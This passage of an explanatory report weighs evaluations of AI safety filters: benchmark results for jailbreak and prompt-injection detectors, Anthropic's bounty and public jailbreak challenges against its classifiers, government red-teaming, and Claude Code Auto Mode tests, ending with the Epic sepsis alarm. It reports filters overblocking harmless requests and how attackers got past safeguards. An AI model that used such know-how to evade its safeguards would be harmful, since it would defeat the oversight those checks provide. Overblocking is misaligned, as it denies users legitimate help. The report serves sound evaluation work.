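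| OpenAI omni-moderation | Dedicated | 74.1% | 2.3% | 0.34 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Dedicated | 70.4% | 2.0% | 0.29 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | Dedicated | 18.3% | 0.0% | 0.03 |

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard caught more harmful prompts than any other filter tested and wrongly blocked none of the harmless ones. But the test included only 300 harmless prompts, so the filter could wrongly block as many as 1 percent of such prompts by the rule of three, or 1.3 percent by the method Waibl and colleagues used. At the higher rate, a service that handles 100,000 harmless messages a day could wrongly block 1,300 of them.

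Qwen3Guard labels prompts safe, controversial or unsafe, and the 94.9 percent also depends on using strict mode, which treats controversial prompts as harmful. In loose mode it would have caught only 82.3 percent. Strict mode did not add false positives in this test, but every harmless prompt was clearly harmless. A buyer whose customers ask about medicines or crime novels would probably see more false positives.

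The best systems differ little in accuracy. Neither gpt-oss-120b nor Ministral 3B caught significantly fewer harmful prompts than Qwen3Guard, so speed and cost matter more in choosing among them. Cost depends largely on how the buyer runs the filter. Qwen3Guard cost about 13 cents per 1,000 prompts when it processed them one at a time and 0.4 cents in large batches. In the study, gpt-oss-120b cost about 6 cents per 1,000 prompts through an online service.

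An overall detection rate can also hide a weakness that matters to a particular buyer. OpenAI's moderation filter caught 74 percent of all harmful prompts but only 38 percent of those in the category that includes scams, phishing and misinformation, which a bank might care about most. Across all systems, the average detection rate ranged from 91 percent for harm to minors to 66 percent for a category that includes plagiarism and spam.

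Lakera Guard wrongly blocked about one in five everyday requests, more than 100 times the 0.16 percent rate that Lakera advertises. The default settings must explain part of the gap, but a gap this large is a good reason to ask which prompts the advertised rate is based on.

### Results on jailbreaks and prompt injection

Lakera Guard had the highest detection rate on jailbreaks, 95.3 percent, but it also flagged 81.9 percent of the harmless prompts. Every other dedicated detector flagged more than a quarter of the harmless prompts. The general models had lower false positive rates. GPT-5.2 caught 90.5 percent of jailbreaks with 15.9 percent false positives, and GPT-5.4 caught 86.4 percent with 12.5 percent false positives.

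The 81.9 percent figure does not apply to ordinary traffic, because many of the harmless prompts in this test wrap an innocent request in a jailbreak, and few real customers write that way. Waibl and colleagues suggest that many dedicated detectors react to the surface features of an attack, while general models judge what the person is asking for.

Newer or larger general models mostly had fewer false positives but did not catch more attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged 14.4 percent of harmless prompts, compared with 25.6 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while their detection rates differed by about one percentage point. A more capable model may therefore be a better filter mainly because it flags fewer harmless prompts.

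The averages also don't show that 17 of the 19 systems missed one type of attack more than half of the time. The other two caught it more often, but they also flagged most of the harmless prompts written in the same form.

The dedicated detectors did better than the general models at catching prompt injections. Lakera Guard caught 95.6 percent of attacks with a false positive rate of 14.4 percent. PIGuard, a free detector from academic researchers, caught 92.1 percent with a false positive rate of 0.3 percent. No general model caught more than 69.2 percent, but the team had asked those models to look for harm rather than injected instructions. An injected instruction can be harmless in itself, so asking the models to look for injections might narrow the gap.

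PIGuard would be a poor choice for detecting jailbreaks. It caught 72.7 percent of them but wrongly flagged 58.5 percent of harmless prompts. A buyer who chose one filter for both jobs would get weak results on at least one.

### What the injection results mean for 100,000 prompts

Lakera Guard's detection rate on prompt injection is 3.5 percentage points higher than PIGuard's, but the study found that the difference was not statistically significant. The difference in false positives matters far more when attacks are rare. The table applies both filters' error rates to 100,000 prompts, of which 100 are attacks.

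| | Lakera Guard (default) | PIGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught, of 100 | about 96 | about 92 |
| False alarms, of 99,900 harmless prompts | about 14,400 | about 300 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 0.7% | 23% |
| Time to review every alarm at one minute each | about 240 hours | about 6.5 hours |

Lakera Guard catches about four more attacks but also raises about 14,100 more false alarms. If the filter blocks prompts automatically, each false alarm is a legitimate request that fails.

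By the same figures, Lakera Guard raises about 150 false alarms for each attack it catches, so it is worth running only if one successful attack does more harm than 150 false alarms. PIGuard raises about three. Choosing Lakera Guard over PIGuard makes sense only if an attack is at least about 4,000 times as harmful as a false alarm. That could be true for an assistant that can move money, but it is unlikely for one that summarizes news.

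PIGuard's false-positive rate could plausibly be from 0.1 to 0.5 percent, or between 100 and 500 false alarms per 100,000 harmless prompts. Both filters' rates come from two public collections of prompts, which may not resemble a buyer's traffic. PIGuard caught 99 percent of the attacks in one collection and 85 percent in the other.

### A Mistral model that did too well

Waibl and colleagues found a subtle form of train-test contamination in their own test, which can occur even if no system has seen the test items. In their first run, Ministral 3B, a small general model from the French company Mistral, led by a wide margin with a detection rate of about 97 percent. The result was suspicious because a modified Mistral model had written the synthetic harmful prompts.

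They attribute this to statistical patterns that language models leave in their writing. A judge from the same family may recognize these patterns and score well without being better at recognizing harm. To remove the patterns, the researchers had the modified Mistral model rewrite about 7,000 human-written prompts in three ways each, then trained a different model to turn the rewrites back into the originals. They ran the synthetic test prompts through that second model to make them sound more human.

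Ministral 3B's score fell three points, to about 94 percent, and no other system's score moved much. But the researchers reworded only 380 of the 1,100 prompts. Three points on the whole test is about 33 prompts, so Ministral 3B probably lost about nine points on the reworded ones.

They then checked whether the rewording had fixed the problem. On the reworded prompts, models from the Mistral family no longer had an unusual advantage over other systems. Four commercial AI-text detectors, including GPTZero, flagged the original synthetic prompts as machine-written but scored the reworded ones about the same as human writing. The detector test used only five prompts of each kind, and such detectors measure machine style in general rather than Mistral's.

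The replies are harder to check because an uncensored model wrote all of them and there are no human-written ones for comparison, so the researchers can only assume that rewording worked there too. Ministral 3B ranks first on replies with 96.1 percent, but its 0.3-point lead over Qwen3Guard could easily be due to chance, and it wrongly flagged 6.9 percent of the harmless replies.

The team used Claude Haiku 4.5 to select the best synthetic prompts from a larger pool and also tested it as a filter, which may also have biased the results. Haiku caught 77 percent of the synthetic harmful prompts but only 58 percent of the other harmful prompts, the largest gap of any system. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the second largest. Waibl and colleagues acknowledge that Haiku may have favored prompts that Claude models find easy. If so, the published scores overstate how well both models perform, although neither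 ranks near the top on prompts.

Outsiders could not have found these problems from a ranking alone. A seller who tests a filter on synthetic prompts could unknowingly have the same problem, so buyers should ask which model wrote the test prompts and which model the filter is based on.

### How a seller could reply

BELLS-O tested Lakera's filter on default settings, but the company offers to tune it for each application. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, which counted only Lakera's high-confidence alarms, the filter wrongly blocked 12.7 percent of items that were harder than everyday requests. BELLS-O shows one setting per product, with Qwen3Guard's loose mode as the main exception, so it cannot rule out that a tuned Lakera Guard would beat PIGuard.

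This objection is reasonable, but it does not support the advertised rate. Customers start with the default settings, and outsiders cannot check the rates after tuning, which come from the company and its customers' data. An outside test could settle the matter by tuning each filter to the same false-positive rate on one part of the data, then comparing detection rates on the rest.

Lakera could also dispute what counts as harmless. Waibl and colleagues label a prompt by what the person wants, so an innocent question in a jailbreak wrapper counts as harmless. A security company could reply that someone who uses such a wrapper is probing for weaknesses, and that customers pay to have those attempts blocked. Many of the false positives in the jailbreak test would then be correct detections.

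Both definitions are reasonable, and the right one depends on what the buyer wants to block. But the dispute does not affect the finding that Lakera Guard blocked 20.3 percent of everyday requests, since those requests had no wrapper.

Scoring rules can also raise or lower other systems' results. Anthropic's own safety classifiers sometimes stopped Claude Sonnet 4.6 before it gave a verdict, and the study counted each stop as a "harmful" verdict. Leaving those cases out would lower the model's false-positive rate on jailbreaks from 14.4 to 3.5 percent. The smaller gpt-oss-20b gave no usable verdict on about a fifth of the content moderation prompts. The study left those prompts out of the model's scores, so its 61.9 percent detection rate covers only the rest.

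The study has other limits, most of which the researchers list themselves. Its content moderation tests are almost entirely in English, and it includes no multi-turn conversations, borderline requests or real customer traffic. Its attacks are fixed, whereas real attackers adapt to the filter. The researchers judged the prompts themselves and did not measure how often independent labelers would agree. They could not get access to two commercial filters.

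The results will also go out of date. Waibl and colleagues compared their final scores with a single run about six months earlier. Of the 22 systems with prompt scores from both runs, 17 had moved by less than about two points, and many of the larger changes came from the team's revisions to its scoring or settings. Lakera Guard's false-positive rate on everyday requests had risen from 16.0 to 20.3 percent, which the researchers think was probably due to an update by the vendor. By the final runs, xAI had withdrawn Grok 4.1 Fast, one of the models in the study.

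### Safety-Flag and the direction of errors

In September 2026, a smaller study, *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), tested six open general models and four dedicated filters on the same items, plus three more models for reference. It drew about 200 items from each of seven public benchmarks, half harmful and half harmless. Part of the work relied on computing resources supported by the US National Science Foundation and on credits from OpenAI.

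Two general models show why accuracy is a poor guide. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 85 percent of harmless content and missed 8 percent of harmful content. OLMo-2-7B wrongly flagged 10 percent and missed 54 percent. The choice between them depends on which mistake does more damage and how common harmful content is. Hu combines these in a cost for each item. With $b$, $F$ and $D$ again standing for the base rate, false-positive rate and detection rate, and $\lambda$ for the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss, it is

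$$\text{cost} = (1-b)F + b\lambda(1-D).$$

If 5 percent of content is harmful, OLMo misclassifies 12 percent of items and Gemma-2-9B, which has the best overall score among the five models Hu ranks, misclassifies 26 percent. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, OLMo is the better filter, even though it misses more than half of the harmful content. However, a filter that flags nothing would misclassify only 5 percent. Given its miss and false-alarm rates, OLMo is better than no filter only if a miss is at least about four times as bad as a false alarm, or more than 200 times as bad if only one item in 1,000 is harmful.

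All four dedicated filters had lower false positive rates than the general models, which averaged 33 percent. This result isn't directly comparable with the jailbreak results in BELLS-O, where the dedicated detectors did worse, because Hu tested filters for harmful content, not jailbreak detectors, and compared them with small open models instead of the leading commercial ones. Some of his harmless items also come from a benchmark whose prompts are written to resemble harmful requests.

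The studies agree that dedicated filters can miss a lot of harmful content outside the types of harm they cover. ShieldGemma 9B, whose policy covers only four types of harm, missed half of the harmful items in Safety-Flag. The smaller ShieldGemma 2B missed more than four in five harmful items in BELLS-O.

Hu also tested having human reviewers handle the half of the items on which a model was least confident. For Gemma, this cut the error rate on the remaining items from 17 to 8 percent. For OLMo, about a quarter of the remaining decisions were still wrong, because it was often confident when it made mistakes. A buyer who plans to have staff check doubtful cases therefore needs to know whether the filter tends to be less confident when it is wrong.

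Results also depend on the exact instructions. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag," four of twelve model-benchmark combinations switched from mostly false alarms to mostly misses, or the reverse. Other tests support the concern about over-blocking. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 filters and reports that some block large amounts of safe content, though the balance between false alarms and misses varies widely among filters. *Omni-UBench* (2026) finds that filters react too strongly to superficial wording.

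### NSS Labs' framework for testing filters

In March 2026, the security testing company NSS Labs published a framework for testing guardrails rather than a ranking of them. NSS Labs (2026) developed it with Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and the network security company F5. According to *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears* (Knowles, 2026), the framework covers threats in user input, sensitive data leaking through output, and safeguards for AI agents that can act on their own. Under the framework, tests should be independent, adversarial and close to real use, and there should be plans for when a filter fails.

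The framework would help a buyer ask who tested a product and under what conditions. Unlike BELLS-O, it also covers data leaks and agents. But reports on its release mention no scores for named products, so the framework does not help a buyer choose between two filters today.

All three partner companies sell guardrails. F5's *Setting the standard* says that the result was "Not a vendor pitch" and that the partners see failures in large companies that most vendors never encounter. That experience is useful, but the partners have an interest in tests that their own products pass. A framework can limit this conflict of interest if someone else picks the test items and publishes every result.

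F5 advertises that SecureIQLab, a testing company, gave its filter a "security score of 98.36%." Before relying on that number, a buyer would need to know whether the score drops when the filter blocks harmless prompts. In the BELLS-O jailbreak test, Lakera Guard would have scored about 95 percent if only attacks counted, but it also flagged about 82 percent of the harmless prompts.

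## A jailbreak filter tested by paid attackers

BELLS-O used a fixed set of attacks, so it did not test how well a filter holds up against people who change their prompts each time it blocks them. To learn that, a company has to let people attack the filter. Anthropic has done so repeatedly with Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that guard its Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

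*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which has two filters. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks Claude's reply as Claude writes it and can cut it off. The researchers, nearly all at Anthropic, wrote a "constitution" of permitted and forbidden topics, had a language model write example prompts and replies for each, and trained the filters on those. Anthropic's announcement of the work, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example that the rules permit recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

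### What a fixed list of attacks cannot measure

The researchers also ran a fixed test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts they generated. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 86 percent of the prompts worked without the filters and 4.4 percent worked with them. The 4.4 percent is the success rate for one list of prompts, but an attacker needs only one prompt that works. If every new attempt had an independent 4.4 percent chance of working, an attacker would have a better than even chance of at least one success in 16 attempts and a 95 percent chance in 67.

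A real attacker's attempts aren't independent of each other. Attackers who learn from each refusal will succeed more often than if their attempts were independent, while those who keep repeating a bad idea will succeed less often. A fixed list of prompts can't show which is more common, because the prompts don't change in response to the filter.

Waibl and colleagues deliberately excluded from BELLS-O prompts that a program refines against a particular model. That is sensible when comparing many filters, but it omits the attacks most likely to work. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tried four families of automated attack on two newer models, using 7,826 harmful requests. Disguising a request in a fixed way almost never worked, and most successes came from programs that adjusted their approach after each reply.

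### The rules of the exercise

Anthropic recruited its attackers through HackerOne, a company that runs reward programs for finding security flaws. It received 800 applications and invited 405 people based on their experience, available time and ethical judgment. Participants included professors, professional testers of language models and newcomers. Only 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 prompts and ran into the filters at least three times. A responsible test about weapons has to include ethical screening, but that screening excludes the people the filters are meant to stop.

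Participants had about two months to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the report answered, and paid $95,000 in total. It was looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on the great majority of questions in a subject. An answer counted if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as the answers of a model with no safeguards. A language model graded the answers using a checklist for each question.

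Participants knew how the system was built. After a first submission, most could try once more and knew which of their answers had passed. A real attacker without expertise would find it much harder to tell a good answer from a bad one. But Anthropic paid once an answer reached half the detail, and Sharma and colleagues concede that people with stronger incentives might have found more powerful attacks.

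The announcement's figure of more than 3,000 hours is the low end of an estimate. Sharma and colleagues calculated about 4,720 hours from usage logs, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417. They calibrated the logs against participants' self-reported hours, which could make the total too high.

### What the attackers achieved

None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, even at half detail. Nine answered more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report answered more than five, and the most successful participant reached six by combining several reports. More than 30 reports answered the easiest question at half detail and only four answered the hardest, so a different choice of ten questions could have changed the result considerably.

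One reported attack did seem to succeed completely. Anthropic traced it to an error in the surrounding software and didn't count it, because the filters had correctly flagged the text. That is fair for judging the filters alone, but a customer relies on the whole product and would have counted the attack as a break.

Sharma and colleagues also think that the highest-scoring reports mostly exploited the grading method and that many of the answers were less useful than their scores imply. They reran a tenth of the participants' prompts on several versions of the model. The version without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16 percent of them, the version with ordinary safety training to about 14 percent, and the version with both filters to 0.5 percent. Most of the prompts therefore failed even without safety training, and ordinary safety training stopped few of the rest.

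The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that the goal was a single universal jailbreak, because one that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed a gap. Anthropic's reason for the rule is that a novice needs reliable answers at nearly every step of a long process. In a simplified model, Sharma and colleagues give their best attacker a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting all the answers in a ten-step process is then $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6 percent. But this assumes the steps are independent and Claude is the only source. Someone who gets six answers from Claude may find the other four in a library, so Willison's objection still has some merit.

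### What the filters cost

The version that the 183 people attacked was unusable as a product because it refused about 44 percent of Claude.ai traffic. Anthropic then built an improved version that covered only chemical weapons. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and used 23.7 percent more computing power than Claude alone. The 0.38-point increase became the headline figure, but when the researchers applied the same improvements to the full range of weapons topics that the attackers had faced, the false-positive rate was about 1.74 percent.

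The paid attackers never tested either improved version. The paper's abstract reports thousands of hours of human attacks and a 0.38 percent increase in refusals, but the attacks were on the earlier version and the refusal figure is for an improved one.

### The public demonstration

From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to break a filter for chemical weapons questions. There were eight questions, and participants had to pass each one to reach the next. Two days in, the company added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

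Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days. Four entrants did in the last two, and Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total. It judged one of their methods universal and another borderline. Its count of 339 participants, who spent about 3,700 hours, includes only people who passed at least one question. In all, 13,960 people tried, spending more than 10,000 hours.

Attackers found no universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours of the first exercise and one in 3,700 hours of the demonstration. These results are compatible. By the rule of three, which applies to hours as well as trials, finding none in 3,000 hours is consistent with a true rate as high as one per 1,000 hours. Finding one in 3,700 hours is consistent with a rate anywhere from one per 660 hours to one per 100,000 hours or more.

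Breaking the filters was in some ways easier in the demonstration than it would be on a live service. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week. On a live service, it could also investigate users who kept triggering them. But the grader refused to grade about 1 percent of submissions, including 10 percent of those for the fourth question. Anthropic later worked out that a better grader would have changed the outcome of 0.26 percent of all submissions, and it regraded the two participants who had stopped one question short.

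### The successor system

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) reports further attacks on the old design and tests of three replacements. The final version starts with a check that needs very little compute and works on the numbers Claude computes internally while it writes. This check covers all traffic and sends about 5.5 percent of exchanges to a larger filter, which considers the prompt and the reply together.

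The table counts "high-risk" breaks, meaning attacks that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | High-risk breaks | Attack prompts sent | Breaks per 100,000 prompts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (old design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old design | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One filter for both prompt and reply | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
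| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Anthropic puts the final version's extra computing at about 1 percent, down from 23.7 percent, a large saving that is hard to dispute. The company also advertises 87 percent fewer refusals, which compares the final version's refusal rate of 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent from 2025. The drop is about a third when measured against the old design as tested in the same paper, and two of the other systems refused less often than the final one.

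The evidence for better protection is weaker than it looks in the table. If the final version were no better than the old design, 198,000 prompts would produce 3.7 breaks on average, but there would be at most one break about 12 percent of the time. If it were only as good as the two-stage version, there would be at most one break about half the time. These calculations treat the prompts as independent, but many came from the same people, so the evidence is weaker still. Anthropic also changed the rewards and the questions between rounds.

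Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version and found no universal jailbreak. They had found none in the two-stage version either, but according to a footnote, experts outside the reward program did, with substantial effort and automated tools. So when a reward program turns up no universal jailbreak, this shows only that its participants didn't find one.

A successful attack may also leave the attacker with a worse model. On very difficult science questions, one attack on the old design cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74 percent to 32 percent, and another cut it to 49 percent. The gap between the two results worries Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that someone could find an attack that reduces accuracy less.

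Average refusal rates don't show who gets refused. Sharma and colleagues noticed that false alarms were more common on chemistry questions. In June 2026, a writer for Understanding AI asked Anthropic's newer Fable 5 model "What is protein?" and the filters moved the conversation to a less capable model (*Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*). Soon afterward the same question got a normal answer. The refusal rates above are therefore a poor guide to what a biology student would encounter on a later model.

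### What government testers found

Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), have attacked several versions of the filters. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave them much more help than it gave the public, including unguarded models, internal documents and the filters' scores during the attacks. They found universal jailbreaks, one of which led Anthropic to redesign the system instead of patching it.

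UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the institute's work on many companies' models. The institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. It also compared two models, released six months apart, on questions about biological misuse. An expert broke the earlier model in 10 minutes using a public method, but needed more than seven hours and a new method to break the later one. Protection was much weaker outside biology, and more capable models were not reliably harder to break.

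Seven hours is far less than 1,700, but the larger figure adds up the time of everyone who tried, including the many who failed, so it grows with the number of attackers. The time a skilled person needs to succeed is a better measure of how hard a system is to break. In Anthropic's own tests, that time was also fairly short. The four universal jailbreaks of the old design took an average of 27 hours each, by the attackers' accounts, and the single break of the final version took 30.

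In January 2026, Anthropic wrote that no red-teamer had yet discovered a universal jailbreak of its new system. A month later, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks "against the best defended systems." Better defenses have made jailbreaks harder but not impossible, and automation may make them easier again.

### From attackers' hours to an estimate of risk

Whether 30 hours is enough protection depends on what the attacker wants and how long they would keep trying. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a company could work this out. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated limit. The paper's example concerns a hypothetical company and a "novice," someone with little expertise and less than $30,000.

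First, experts write a set of harmful requests that represent what a novice would need. Skilled attackers then try to get answers, and the company records how many requests each has completed after each hour. A separate team measures how much time account bans would add. These results go into a model of the expected harm per year:

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

Here $a$ is the number of attempts a year, $D$ is the damage one success does, $f(t)$ describes how much time people are willing to spend, and $p(t)$ is the chance of success after time $t$. Safeguards change only $p(t)$, increasing the time needed to reach a given chance of success. The company calculates $R$ with the guarded assistant and again with no assistant, and the difference is the risk the product adds.

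In an invented example, 50 people a year start a harmful project that takes 30 days with an unguarded assistant. One in five would persist that long, and one in ten of those would succeed, so there is one success a year. If evading the safeguards adds 60 days and only 4 percent of people would persist for 90, successes fall to 0.2 a year. If there would be 0.1 successes a year without any AI, the safeguards reduce the number the assistant adds from 0.9 a year to 0.1.

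By this reasoning, 30 hours of searching adds little to a project that lasts months. A novice would need longer than Anthropic's attackers did, but could also copy or buy someone else's jailbreak. Filters therefore depend on other safeguards. An attacker who needs 20 attempts to get past a filter that blocks 95 percent of them will set it off about 19 times, which gives the company good reason to close the account.

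The other defense is a fast response. Clymer and colleagues simulate a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes the safeguards useless. With their example numbers, the risk takes three months to pass the limit because harmful projects take time. A company that fixes the problem or restricts access within one month therefore stays below it. If a jailbreak let someone do serious harm in a few days, a month would be too slow, and the paper leaves that case unsolved.

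The argument depends on many judgments, including that the paid attackers are more capable than the novices, that the test requests match what novices would ask, and that time is the only obstacle an assistant removes. Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy model with "highly uncertain parameters" and admit that some of its assumptions are false. They recommend cautious values but warn that too much caution would produce constant false alarms. The calculation is still more useful than a count of hours, because a critic can see which number to dispute.

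In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and another model, Mythos 5, under a US government order over a reported jailbreak that concerned hacking rather than weapons. Anthropic called the jailbreak "narrow, non-universal" and said that other public models had the same abilities, so the company and the government disagreed about what counts as a serious break. The models returned less than a month later. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new filter blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases." That figure covers one known technique, so it has the same weakness as a score on a fixed list.

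### Zero successes in 720 runs

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, has an Auto Mode in which a filter, instead of the user, approves each action. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that in a 2026 test Anthropic commissioned from the company Trajectory Labs, none of 72 prompt-injection scenarios, each run ten times, succeeded against Claude Opus 5. It also reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger soon succeeded with attacks aimed at that model, in three of five, three of five and four of five tries.

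The 720 runs were ten repeats of each of 72 scenarios, so they are not independent. If repeats of a scenario always gave the same result, there would be only 72 independent trials, and by the rule of three, no successes would put the true success rate below about 4 percent. If all 720 runs were independent, the bound would be about 0.4 percent. The right bound lies between the two, depending on how much the outcome varies between runs of the same scenario.

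Neither bound covers kinds of attack missing from the 72 scenarios, so Rehberger's results don't contradict the zero. His samples are tiny, and he doesn't present them as a general success rate. Three successes in five tries are compatible with a true rate from 15 to 95 percent, but even 15 percent is far above 4 percent.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives two further reasons for caution. Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and nobody had adapted them to the models in the test. The attacks also succeeded against the newest Claude models in only 0.09 percent of runs with Auto Mode and other permission checks switched off, so the test could show very little about what Auto Mode adds.

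Harder tests gave higher figures. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, planted artificial attacks in records of real programming sessions. Auto Mode missed 12 percent of them at first and 7 percent after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic warns that these attacks are more malicious than ordinary use, so 7 percent is not an estimate for real traffic. The Decoder reports that in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers had 15 attempts at each target and succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0 percent of cases.

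Auto Mode may still be better than what it replaces. When Anthropic inserted one dangerous command into the work of 1,053 paid testers, 13.6 percent of them refused it, while Auto Mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Willison (2026) accepts that comparison but points out that 11 percent still got through. On August 8, he asked for more independent confirmation of the prompt-injection result, less than three weeks before Rehberger published his attacks.

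## A hospital sepsis alarm checked by hospitals that used it

A hospital alarm is easier to check than Anthropic's filters, because medical records later show which patients fell ill, while nobody can count the weapons projects the filters have stopped. One alarm looks for sepsis, an uncontrolled response to infection that damages the patient's organs. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has sepsis. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, but the first signs, such as fever and confusion, have many other causes, so staff miss some cases.

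Epic Systems sells medical record software that more than half of American hospitals and health systems used in 2021. Its Epic Sepsis Model, released in 2018, uses data from each patient's record to calculate a risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 to 20 minutes. The software alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold that the hospital chooses. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic built the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

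### The area under the curve

Epic's information sheet listed an area under the curve, or AUC, of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. The AUC is the chance that a random patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a random patient who does not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. For example, if two patients with sepsis score 9 and 4, and three without it score 7, 3 and 1, the patient with sepsis has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

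The AUC is the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold, so a seller cannot raise it by moving the threshold. But the AUC does not depend on how common sepsis is, so a score can rank patients well and still produce mostly false alarms.

### The test at Michigan Medicine

Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, had a license for the model. Karandeep Singh, who chaired its committee on machine learning, was concerned that nobody outside Epic had validated it. Singh, Andrew Wong and others published their own test in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. The test covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021).

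The Michigan team first had to decide which patients had sepsis and when it began. Epic had relied on billing codes, which hospitals assign differently, and had dated sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The team used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and tested the model on scores from before sepsis began. Malcom reports an AUC of 0.63 in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

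At Michigan, a score of 6 or more triggered an alert. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67 percent) and raised an alert for 18 percent of all patients. The other numbers in the table follow from these.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | about 6,100 | about 6,900 |
| No alert | 1,709 | about 29,800 | about 31,500 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

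Staff had to check about eight patients with alerts to find one with sepsis, a precision of 12 percent. This assumes they responded only to each patient's first alert. If they rechecked the patient at every alert, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would need 109 checks to find one case. An alert only doubled the odds of sepsis, from about 1:14 to about 1:7.

Most of the 843 patients did not need the alarm because they got antibiotics in time anyway. The model flagged 183 patients who did not get them in time, or one for every 38 patients with alerts. About 40 percent of the patients it missed, or 680, also lacked timely antibiotics. The alarm therefore flagged about one in five of the patients whose treatment was late, the group it was meant to help.

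### Epic's defense

Epic argued that the model was meant for those 183 patients, according to TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics*. Epic also said that the researchers had chosen a threshold that produced more false positives and had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model, and that customers can see the full formula.

The alerts for the 183 patients could have been a real benefit if staff had acted on them. The complaint about the threshold is weaker. Michigan's hospital committee chose 6, which is within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested. A 2023 study quoted by EHRIntelligence found that higher thresholds reduced false alarms but missed too many cases and delayed detection. The choice of threshold also cannot explain an AUC of 0.63. Because the first version had fixed coefficients, a hospital could change its threshold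 and its staff's response, but not how the model weighed the data.

Michigan's result was also close to other results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies of the model, with a total sample of 922,754, and found an AUC of 0.65.

### Scores that follow the doctor

A sepsis model can perform well in tests by picking up on doctors' responses to suspected sepsis. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 10:00 and orders antibiotics. The model uses antibiotics as an input, so its risk score rises at 10:20. At 10:55 the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A standard test counts this as a warning 35 minutes early, although the doctor suspected sepsis before the score rose. Researchers call this label leakage, because the data used to make the prediction already contains information about the answer.

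Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured its effect on 77,582 stays at Michigan Medicine, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They treated an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which can reveal failing circulation, as a sign that staff suspected sepsis. In 85 percent of the sepsis cases, staff had placed such an order before the patient met the sepsis criteria. The team then scored the model three times on the same patients.

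| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only before any order suggesting suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Leakage probably does not explain the whole drop in the AUC of Epic's model from 0.62 to 0.47. Predicting earlier is harder because the record contains less. At the time of the first suspicious order, patients with sepsis had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders on file, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no doctors' orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, so more than half of the drop in Epic's model could come from the difficulty of predicting earlier.

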